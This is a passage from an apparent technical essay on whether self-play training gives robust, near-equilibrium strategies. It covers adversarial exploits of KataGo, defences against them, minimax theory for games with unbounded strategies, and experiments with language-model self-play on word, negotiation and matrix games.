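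These figures imply that KataGo is very exploitable. If the players take Black and White equally often, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is zero. An adversary that wins 97 games in 100 then has an average payoff of 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles should matter less among highly skilled players. That gives a champion little protection if the strategy that beats it comes from a much less skilled player.

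The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win no games against such programs. People have used the attack more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

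The experiments also suggest that KataGo's training failed to meet the theory's low-regret condition. When KataGo played without search, the cyclic adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, though not against a much earlier one. If it could also have beaten the versions from then until the end of training, a single fixed strategy would have won most games over about three-quarters of training, while copies of KataGo playing each other could only break even. Regret would then have been high, and deploying an average of KataGo's past versions, as the theorem recommends, would not have removed the weakness.

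### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary won steadily less often, and it lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

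In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because resisting an old attack is weak evidence that a program will resist a new one.

The first defence was the developer's own, which by then had run for more than twice as long and included more positions. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. Another adversary uses an attack that doesn't involve a ring, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from recapturing.

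For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round of defence, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually learned to beat every adversary it had met, but it stayed vulnerable to new ones.

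The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore handle a ring that spans the whole board poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, and lost far more often to an adversary that had.

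| Defence | New adversary | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
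| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's compute, but it almost never won once that program searched more. The adversary from the ninth round remained effective against more search, but it used 26 per cent of that program's compute.

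Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that none of the three defences stops an attacker that adapts. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. But finding those attacks takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They also suggest methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as PSRO or DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. PSRO may not work well, because it did worse than ordinary policy-gradient self-play in the small games that Rudolph and colleagues tested.

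### What causes the blind spot?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only plays against an opponent with its own strength and way of judging positions has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a rule for judging groups of stones that fails when a group forms a ring. Their transformer experiment supports this by showing that the weakness doesn't depend on convolutional networks.

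A later experiment complicates the explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One network was purely convolutional and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each then played the original cyclic adversary in 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent.

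Since the convolutional network had learned from human games, self-play can't be the whole cause. Large rings may be too rare in ordinary human and self-play games for a network to learn to judge them. The mixed network's better result suggests that network design also matters. However, Ju and colleagues tested only the old adversary, the kind of attack that Tseng and colleagues found easy to block.

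### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

None of this contradicts the theorems, because the training never met their conditions. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength without a proof of convergence, and KataGo remained a valuable training partner for professionals even though it had a flaw that an expert could learn to exploit. So the lack of a guarantee for a language model's self-play is not, by itself, a reason to expect the training to fail. Go did have advantages, though, including exact scoring and a tree search that is hard to use on text.

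The same evidence is also a reason not to treat strength as a substitute for the guarantee. KataGo beats every human who plays normally, yet its exploitability was close to the maximum, and its self-play ratings did not reveal this. Whether its strength or its exploitability matters more depends on the opponents. Ordinary opponents were not looking for these weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited them before their attack, although Go players had used KataGo heavily for years after its 2019 release. Once Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary to find the weaknesses and published its games, other people could copy the attack by hand.

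## Do the guarantees survive when a strategy is a text of any length?

The theorems on self-play assume that each player has a finite number of pure strategies. Go meets this condition, but a language game may not, because a text has no natural maximum length. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no value.

### The larger-number game

In the standard example, two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) gives ties to player 1, but the tie rule makes no difference.

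Suppose player 1 has to announce a mixed strategy first. Its probabilities add up to 1, so there is a number t large enough that player 1 names a smaller number at least 99 per cent of the time. Player 2 can name t and win at least 99 per cent of games, or name a large enough number to win at least 99.9 per cent. Player 1 therefore can't guarantee any positive chance of winning. If player 2 announces first, the same argument gives player 1 a near-certain win. If a win for player 1 counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two sides of the minimax equation are 0 and 1.

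The game has no equilibrium either. In any pair of strategies, at least one player wins no more than half the time, and that player could almost always win by switching to a large enough number. Exploitability is undefined here because it measures a loss relative to the value of the game, which this game lacks.

A learner that replies to its latest copy with the next integer counts upwards forever. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, this game is transitive, so each new copy is stronger than all the earlier ones, but the millionth copy is as easy to beat as the first.

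Averaging doesn't help, because the players can't both have low regret. Over T rounds, the two players win a total of T times. In hindsight, each could have won all T rounds by naming a number larger than any the opponent used. Their regrets therefore add up to 2T − T = T, whatever learning algorithm they use.

### Triangles in the payoff table

The start of the payoff table shows what goes wrong. Each entry is the result for player 1.

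| Player 1 names | Player 2 names 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | loss | loss | loss | loss |
| 2 | win | win | loss | loss | loss |
| 3 | win | win | win | loss | loss |
| 4 | win | win | win | win | loss |
| 5 | win | win | win | win | win |

The wins form a triangle. A game has a triangular sub-matrix if you can get this pattern by deleting rows and columns from its table and reordering the rest. Its size is the number of rows left, which is five here. In the full larger-number game, the triangle is infinite.

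*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) proved that the minimax theorem holds for every win-lose game whose triangles have a maximum size, even if the players have infinitely many strategies. The full theorem also covers games with triangles of every finite size but no infinite triangle, if their VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of player 2's strategies against which player 1's strategies can produce every possible pattern of wins and losses.

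Holzman showed that the extra condition is unnecessary. If a win-lose game doesn't contain the larger-number game, it has a value, and so does every game made by removing some of its strategies. The converse is also true, because the larger-number game itself has no value.

A player may be able to approach a value in this sense but never secure it. In a game that Hanneke and colleagues call "Guess My Number", Alice picks a number and wins unless Bob guesses it in one try. If she picks at random from 1 to N, she wins with a probability of at least 1 − 1/N, which approaches 1 as N grows, so the value is a certain win for her. But every strategy gives some number a positive probability, and Bob can guess that number, so no strategy guarantees the win and the game has no equilibrium. A player who hides a password of any length from an opponent with one guess is in Alice's position. This is a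 much milder failure, since Alice can make her risk as small as she likes.

A game that contains an infinite triangle can still have a value. In Holzman's example, player 2 has the extra option of naming infinity, which beats every integer, so player 2 can always win. In a language game where a proof checker decides the winner, a complete and correct proof could have the same role as infinity, because a longer text would do no better.

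### A judge that prefers the longer answer

Suppose two copies of a language model answer the same question and a judge always picks the longer answer. The players are in effect naming integers, and the larger one wins. This game has no value, and self-play would produce longer and longer answers.

The two sides of the minimax equation differ even when the preference for longer answers is only partial. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time. Player 2 can almost always write more than player 1, whatever mixture of lengths player 1 announces, and so hold player 1 to about 40 per cent. If player 2 announces first, player 1 can get about 60 per cent.

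Holzman reports that Hanneke extended the result to games with other bounded payoffs. The forbidden pattern is then an infinite triangle in which a fixed gap separates the payoffs on one side of the diagonal from those on the other. A judge that stopped rewarding length after 500 words wouldn't create such a triangle through length alone.

In practice, developers limit how many tokens a model can write. A limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, makes the game finite, so it has a value. If the judge always prefers the longer answer and splits ties evenly, a player can guarantee itself an even chance of winning only by writing all 1,000 tokens every time, because a player that sometimes stops earlier wins less than half its games against one that never does. Self-play that converged to equilibrium would therefore produce answers padded to the limit, whatever their content.

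This equilibrium also depends entirely on the limit. If the developer raised it to 1,001 tokens, the previously unbeatable strategy would lose every game to an opponent that wrote one more token.

### The cost of going through every text

A length limit makes the number of strategies finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 texts, counting shorter texts as padded with blanks.

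The number of rounds that self-play needs is nevertheless modest. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound for multiplicative weights says that a player's average regret after T rounds is at most

√(ln N / 2T),

where N is the number of pure strategies. Here ln N is 5,000 × ln 10, or about 11,500. The combined exploitability of the average strategies is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. To bring it down to 0.1, each player needs an average regret of 0.05, so

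T = 11,500 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2.3 million.

AlphaGo Zero played more than twice as many games in its first three days of training. Doubling the limit to 2,000 tokens would square the number of texts but only double the number of rounds.

The obstacle is the work in each round, because multiplicative weights has to update the probability of every text, which requires 10^5000 scores. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) explain that the algorithm's regret depends on the logarithm of N, but its computing time grows in proportion to N. They also note that any algorithm that can only look up individual payoffs needs time proportional to N in general.

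The number of rounds is modest only if the players write their texts without seeing each other's. In a conversation, a pure strategy must specify a reply to every possible message. A player who answers one 1,000-token message with another has (10^5000)^(10^5000) pure strategies. The logarithm of that number is larger than 10^5000, and so is the number of rounds in the bound.

### Searching for best responses instead

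Practical algorithms avoid listing every strategy by searching for one good strategy at a time. The theory models this search as a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes an opponent's mixed strategy and returns a pure strategy that does best against it. The double oracle method, on which PSRO is based, uses such an oracle.

Even a perfect best-response oracle is not enough to make equilibria fast to approximate in general. Hazan and Koren prove that with instant best responses, the time needed to approximate an equilibrium of a game with N strategies falls from about N to about √N, and that no algorithm can do better on every game. For 10^5000 texts, √N is 10^2500. Their count includes the time spent writing down the mixed strategies given to the oracle, so it leaves open whether a few calls with very large mixtures would be enough. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical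 Learning* (2022) proves that if each mixture contains at most S strategies, the number of calls must be at least of order √N/S, apart from logarithmic factors.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases are games where the outcome of one match is little help in predicting any other. Language games should be more regular, because changing one word of an answer often makes little difference to its score.

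*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) shows that best responses can solve even infinite games if the games are regular enough. In its version of double oracle, the players take turns adding a best response instead of both adding one in every round. For win-lose games, this method reaches an approximate equilibrium of the whole game if the size of the game's triangles is bounded. A similar condition gives the same guarantee for games with other payoffs.

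How long this takes depends on the game's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner has to predict, one match at a time, whether an unknown opposing strategy will beat various others. If the longer answer always wins and the limit is 1,000 tokens, the only unknown is the opponent's length. Each mistake can rule out half the remaining lengths, so the dimension is only nine, even though there are 10^5000 possible texts. In a game with no such regularity, it could be as high as log₂(10^5000), or about 16,600.

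The difference matters because, in the result by Assos and colleagues, the worst-case number of iterations is exponential in this dimension. The algorithm often finishes much sooner, but developers can't easily find out their game's dimension in advance, since computing it is hard even for finite games.

Conversation may make matters worse, because speakers take turns. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that double oracle can take exponentially long in games where players move in sequence, if an adversary decides how the algorithm breaks ties. They also prove that it can take exponentially long in partially observable stochastic games, another broad class, no matter how it breaks ties.

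### A language model as the oracle

A language model can look for a best response, but nothing ensures that it will find one. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for best responses by writing strategies as computer programs. In each of 20 iterations, their system computed an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far. It then gave the model the source code of the programs in that mixture, or a summary of them, and asked for a program that would beat the mixture.

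One test game was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times. A program can remember earlier throws and look for patterns in its opponent's play. The researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs, most of which a good player can exploit. The table gives average points per match over five runs.

| How the system produced each new strategy | Average result against the 43 programs | Loss to the most damaging program |
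|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt, from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Language model, up to ten revisions, from summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Language model, up to ten revisions, from source code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model with evolutionary search (AlphaEvolve) | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The language model was a far better oracle than the neural network, and more search generally reduced the worst loss. However, the loss never reached zero, even though the equilibrium strategy, throwing at random, can be written in one line of code and would average zero against every opponent. The losses in the table are only lower bounds on the true exploitability, because nobody designed the 43 programs to beat these strategies.

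The versions with revisions also required less than a best response. They stopped revising once the new program no longer lost to the mixture on average, even if another program could have beaten the mixture by a wide margin.

With an exact oracle, double oracle stops when neither player's best response improves on the current mixture, which proves that the mixture is an equilibrium. If a language model acts as the oracle and finds no improvement, there may be none, or the model may not be good enough to find one. The failed attack on the AlphaZero chess replica left the same uncertainty.

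### One network instead of a mixture

A trained model is also limited to strategies that its network can represent. The minimax theorem relies on a player who can use either of two strategies also being able to choose between them at random. A network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce such a mixture of two other networks' behaviour.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) explains that a game between single networks may have no equilibrium. The general minimax theorem requires the payoff to be concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, and this no longer holds when the players choose network weights. In an extreme case, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when each network can only ever output one move.

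Gidel and colleagues recover an approximate result for many such games, because the payoff is still well behaved as a function of the networks' behavior. If the players can choose among networks at random, an equilibrium exists. A mixture of relatively few networks comes close to it, and a single larger network can reproduce that mixture. Language models seem well suited to reproducing mixtures, since the first few words a model samples can determine which plan the rest of its text follows.

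The theorem guarantees that a suitable pair of networks exists, but not that training will find it. It also covers only players of limited capacity, so an opponent with a larger network or an added search procedure may still beat these networks.

### Why tree search is hard to use on text

AlphaGo Zero didn't have exact best responses either, but at every move it could improve on its network's initial choice with little compute. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, explained in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Building AlphaGo from scratch*, 2026) why this is hard to do with language models.

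Jang compared tree search with reinforcing whatever the winner did. Suppose two equally good programs play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 to 49 because it happened to find one better move in one game. Reinforcing all the winners' moves would mix that one useful example with thousands that teach the program nothing. Tree search instead gives the network a better target for every move, including moves in games it lost.

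Language models usually learn in the first way. As Jang described it, training treats a whole text as one action with one score, so a correct answer reinforces every token in the text, including any that didn't help.

He gave two reasons why tree search suits Go better than text. The search in Go decides where to look next partly by counting how often it has tried each move. A step in a chain of reasoning can take so many forms that a model will almost never produce the same one twice, so these counts carry little information. Go programs can also stop a line of play early and estimate who is winning, because every finished game has a definite result, and a network can learn from those results to judge unfinished games. It is much harder to tell whether a half-finished argument will lead to a solution. A search that relied on poor estimates might favour steps that are obviously correct but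 don't solve the problem.

Jang suggested a substitute used in games where search is impractical, such as StarCraft. Developers can hold an opponent fixed, train a policy to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and use that policy's choices as targets for the main network. Repeating this for a range of opponents trains the network to do well against the group. But each of those policies is again only an approximate best response, and training one takes far more computation than searching before a single move.

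He said it was still an open question whether tree search would return. He thought it might suit mathematics, where a solver can back up and compare different paths, better than something like a business negotiation.

### Equilibrium over a list of prompts

Shrinking the game can also restore an equilibrium. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a framework in which each player chooses a prompt and a fixed language model turns it into an action. An equilibrium exists if each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random. With 100 prompts each, the payoff table has only 10,000 entries. Researchers could estimate every entry by playing games, and if the game is zero-sum, a computer could solve it directly.

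The equilibrium covers only opponents who choose from the same list and use the same models. The framework holds the models fixed, so it also does not cover self-play that changes their weights. Zhu shows that against a fixed opponent, a player who must act through prompts can never do better than one who can choose any mixture of actions, and may do worse. Suppose the players of rock-paper-scissors have only two prompts, one that makes the model always play rock and one that makes it always play paper. In equilibrium, both players then choose the paper prompt, and an opponent who is free to play scissors can beat them every round.

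## What happens when language models play zero-sum games against themselves?

Several groups have trained language models by self-play on zero-sum games. The models usually got better at the games, and many also scored higher on reasoning tests. But most of the evidence is win rates and test scores, which are a poor measure of how exploitable the models are. When one group compared cooperative and competitive versions of the same game, self-play failed only in the zero-sum version.

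### Learning from the winners in Adversarial Taboo

Cheng and colleagues tested Adversarial Taboo on two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. These models couldn't reliably follow the rules, so the researchers first had GPT-4 play one game for each of 30,000 words and trained the models to imitate the winning side. The models therefore began self-play with some skill, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

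Self-play ran for three rounds. In each round, the researchers froze a copy of the model, had it play both sides of one game for every word on their list, and updated the model on those games. This is offline learning, because the model plays no new games during the update. It saves compute, but the opponent changes only once per round.

The winner scored +1 and the loser −1, but each role learned only from the games it had won, because learning from losses had made training unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. Dropping the losses is roughly equivalent to scoring a win as 1 and a loss or draw as 0. The two scores then add up to 1 in a decided game and 0 in a draw, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the players share an interest in avoiding draws. This may have helped, because two players who stonewall each other are in equilibrium under the official scoring, but under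 the altered scoring a defender facing a draw can guess without risking a lower score.

After each round, the models won more often against GPT-4 on 168 test words. The table shows the geometric mean of their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then general instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
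| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the self-play stage also included general instruction data to preserve the models' language ability. One round of self-play scored 0.5 and 0.3 points higher than training on that data alone, and three rounds scored 1.4 and 1.0 points higher. The gains are small, and the tables don't include margins of error.

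### Three small games and a shared network

*SPIRAL* replaced the single word game with three small games and the frozen batches with continuous updates. The games are tic-tac-toe, a three-card betting game called Kuhn Poker, and Simple Negotiation, where two players trade resources that they value differently. A trade could leave both players richer, but training scores the outcome as a win for one and a loss for the other, so the game is zero-sum. One network plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which side it is playing.

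Sharing a network complicates the updates. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, the result the learner would expect, from each reward, so that surprising results count for more. But the average result over both sides of a zero-sum game is always zero, so a single baseline would do nothing. The researchers instead keep a separate baseline b for each role in each game and update it by

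b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R,

where R is the role's latest result. The update to the network then depends on R − b. Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games and loses the rest. The baselines settle near 0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second. A win then counts as 0.4 for the first player and 1.6 for the second, who had to overcome a disadvantage. The researchers call this role-conditioned advantage estimation.

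Without separate baselines, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on maths tests fell from 35 to 12 per cent. In different places, the paper dates this collapse to within 100 updates, around update 150 and after update 200. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The researchers attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The game's rules did not prevent it, because they score only the moves and not the reasoning behind them.

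The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents to test whether a changing opponent mattered. The model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks was 34.0 before training and rose to 43.4 after self-play. It fell to 29.6 after training against Mistral-Small-3 and to 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random.

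The researchers conclude that a fixed opponent lets the learner exploit weaknesses that don't change, whereas self-play keeps presenting new challenges. Their figures also suggest the simpler explanation that a copy of the learner is always well matched to it. At update 16, the learner had yet to win a game against Gemini, and by update 384 it won 62.5 per cent. In self-play, the model won 50 to 52 per cent of games against a copy from 16 updates earlier. That win rate doesn't show that the model kept improving, because a model that stayed the same or cycled slowly could also win about half its games.

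Results against other opponents are better evidence of progress. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model trained on all three games won 54.3 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, 53.9 per cent of Kuhn Poker games and 33.2 per cent of negotiations, up from 17.5, 21.5 and 15.6 per cent. It also won 36.1 per cent of games on average in larger versions, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, compared with 18.4 per cent for a model trained to imitate games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

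### One negotiation, from cooperative to zero-sum

If self-play works because the players' payoffs are opposed, it should work worse in a less competitive game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. After exchanging messages, each player privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists divide the items exactly, each player gets what it listed. Otherwise both get nothing.

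Suppose player 1's share is worth X to player 1 and player 2's share is worth Y to player 2. Player 1's reward is X + λY and player 2's is Y + λX. The game is fully cooperative when λ is 1 and zero-sum when λ is −1. When λ is 0, it is the original game, in which each player is rewarded only for its own share.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 for up to ten rounds of 500 games each. After each round, they kept the dialogues with above-average scores and trained the model to imitate them. They also paid 60 crowdworkers to play with the models in the first two versions. The table gives average scores before and after training.

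| Version | Playing with a copy | Playing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Original (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Zero-sum (λ = −1) | Always 0 on average | No full test |

The gains in the first two versions were large. Without this training, GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored only 8.8 and 4.3 when playing with itself. In the zero-sum version, however, the models learned to reach agreements only with copies of themselves. They played 100 games against GPT-4 after each round and did not improve. In preliminary trials, even the best of them routinely failed to reach agreements with people, so the researchers dropped the human test.

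This failure doesn't contradict the theorems, because the zero-sum version has a trivial equilibrium. A player who always demands every item can never score below zero. Either the lists clash and both players get nothing, or the other player has asked for nothing and cannot come out ahead. Both players can secure zero this way, so the value of the game is zero and demanding everything is an unbeatable strategy. A model that never closed a deal could therefore be playing perfectly. Training discouraged this strategy, however. Positive scores were so rare that the researchers also kept games with a score of zero, but only if the players had reached a deal.

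Talking also helps little in this version. Liao and colleagues cite a 1982 result that communication doesn't help fully rational players in a two-player zero-sum game. If a message helped the listener, it would hurt the speaker, who would do better not to send it. The result doesn't apply to Adversarial Taboo, where the messages are the moves that decide the winner.

Even where self-play succeeded, the models hardly learned to bargain. In the original version, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. Among the games that ended in a deal, scores did not rise with more training (the correlation between score and number of training rounds was −0.04). The models made fewer formatting errors and stopped inventing items, but in about half of the games with people, at least one player could have done better without the other doing worse.

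The experiment covers one game and one model, and imitating above-average dialogues isn't a low-regret algorithm. But it directly tests whether a zero-sum payoff predicts practical success, and the result was the opposite of what one might expect from the theory.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on two guessing games that aren't adversarial. Both left the model with a lower benchmark average than Adversarial Taboo did, though the games differ in more than their payoffs. Self-play on Twenty Questions raised the average by 1.4 points over imitation alone, about as much as one round of Adversarial Taboo. Self-play on Guess My City lowered it by 0.7 points, which the researchers attribute to the game's narrow range of topics.

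Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe *MARSHAL* (2025) as using self-play in both cooperative and competitive games, so it doesn't depend on opposed payoffs either. They report that it assigns credit to individual turns and that it improved the models' strategic ability and their results on multi-agent benchmarks. Because the training mixes both kinds of game, these gains can't be credited to the zero-sum games alone.

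### How close do the models come to equilibrium?

Hao and colleagues describe the strong play in *SPIRAL* as "akin to reaching equilibrium". The paper reports no exploitability scores to support this, although two of its games are small enough to measure. A single deal of Kuhn Poker has only 12 information states. Researchers could query the model many times in each state to estimate its action probabilities, then compute its best possible opponent exactly. In larger games, they could train an adversary, as others have done for Go.

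Win rates are a poor substitute, because a model can look like an expert against one opponent and win almost no games against others. *SPIRAL* took models that had each been trained on a single game and tested them on Pig Dice, a dice game that none of them had trained on. The model trained on negotiation won 98.6 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 1.1 per cent against the models trained on the other two games.

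The first player's share of wins in self-play rose from 42.7 to 62.4 per cent during training, which is another hint that the models' play was not close to equilibrium. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and standard Kuhn Poker slightly favours the second player. However, these percentages combine all three games, so the negotiation game may account for some of the imbalance.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured exploitability directly, but in much simpler games. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a table of random payoffs and asked it for both players' equilibrium probabilities. Their score is the combined exploitability of the two strategies, divided by twice the range of the payoffs. They count a game as solved if the best of four attempts scores below 0.10. If two players of rock-paper-scissors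 each chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, they would score 0.125, slightly too high to count as solved.

The untrained model did perfectly on famous textbook games but badly on anonymous tables. Showing it three solved examples cut its success on two-by-two games from 34 to 10 per cent. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was recalling known answers rather than computing new ones.

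They then trained copies of the model only on two-by-two and three-by-three games. One copy learned to imitate exact solutions, and another received a reward that rose as exploitability fell. The table gives the percentage of games solved, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Always choose the move with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
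| Training on an exploitability reward | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Training on exact solutions | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |

Both kinds of training carried over to larger games to some extent, though the results depend partly on giving the models four attempts. On the first attempt, the two models solved 21 and 33 per cent of the five-by-five games. Both almost always failed on random twelve-by-twelve games. The model trained on exact solutions solved 95 per cent of three-by-three games padded to twelve-by-twelve with moves that no sensible player would use, so the size of the table was not the only obstacle.

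Even a direct reward for low exploitability reliably produced near-equilibrium answers only in very small games. Neither model was trained through self-play, so these results don't show what self-play can achieve. Self-play provides a less direct signal, which is who won. But a model might be able to play a good mixture of moves without being able to write down the probabilities.

Nie and colleagues also prove that a model learns nothing from one careless form of self-play, in which each text contains a strategy for both players and is scored once as the row player and once as the column player. A text that earns r in one role earns −r in the other. When GRPO, a standard training algorithm, pools the two rewards, the updates that make the text more likely and less likely cancel exactly. The problem doesn't arise in *SPIRAL*, where each player writes its own text.

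### Does skill at games become skill at reasoning?

The strongest results for transfer come from *SPIRAL*. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The middle column shows models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
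| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 over three random seeds, and imitation averaged 39.6 ± 0.4. Doubling the number of games used for imitation made almost no difference.

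The gain depends heavily on how a model was trained before self-play. The first three models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10 points, while the two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Some of the large gains may therefore come from base models learning to work through a problem and present an answer, which many kinds of training could teach. The base models had worked examples in their prompts, which would reduce this effect but might not remove it.

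A further experiment is better evidence that the games add something. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, slightly higher than the games alone did. Self-play on the games then raised it to about 48, even though the model had already learned to answer maths questions. But no comparison model was trained on more maths problems with the same extra compute.

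The researchers argue that the games help because they teach habits of thought that also work in maths. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the solutions, and looked for patterns in 35 per cent of the games and 45 per cent of the solutions.

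Working through cases is plausibly useful in both settings, and it became more common as maths scores rose. But this doesn't show that the games caused the improvement, since anything that made the model write more careful solutions could have had the same effect. The counts also don't measure whether the reasoning is right. In one printed example of expected value calculation, the model has to average a product over all orderings of a set of numbers, and it multiplies the separate averages. This is wrong because the numbers aren't independent, since each one can appear in only one place.

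### Could uninformative rewards explain the gains?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning could improve a model's maths scores even when the rewards were useless. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that models such as Qwen2.5-Math gained substantially from random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of reward from this work: a coin flip, a reward for wrong answers with a penalty for right ones, and a reward for matching the model's most common answer on problems where that answer is wrong.

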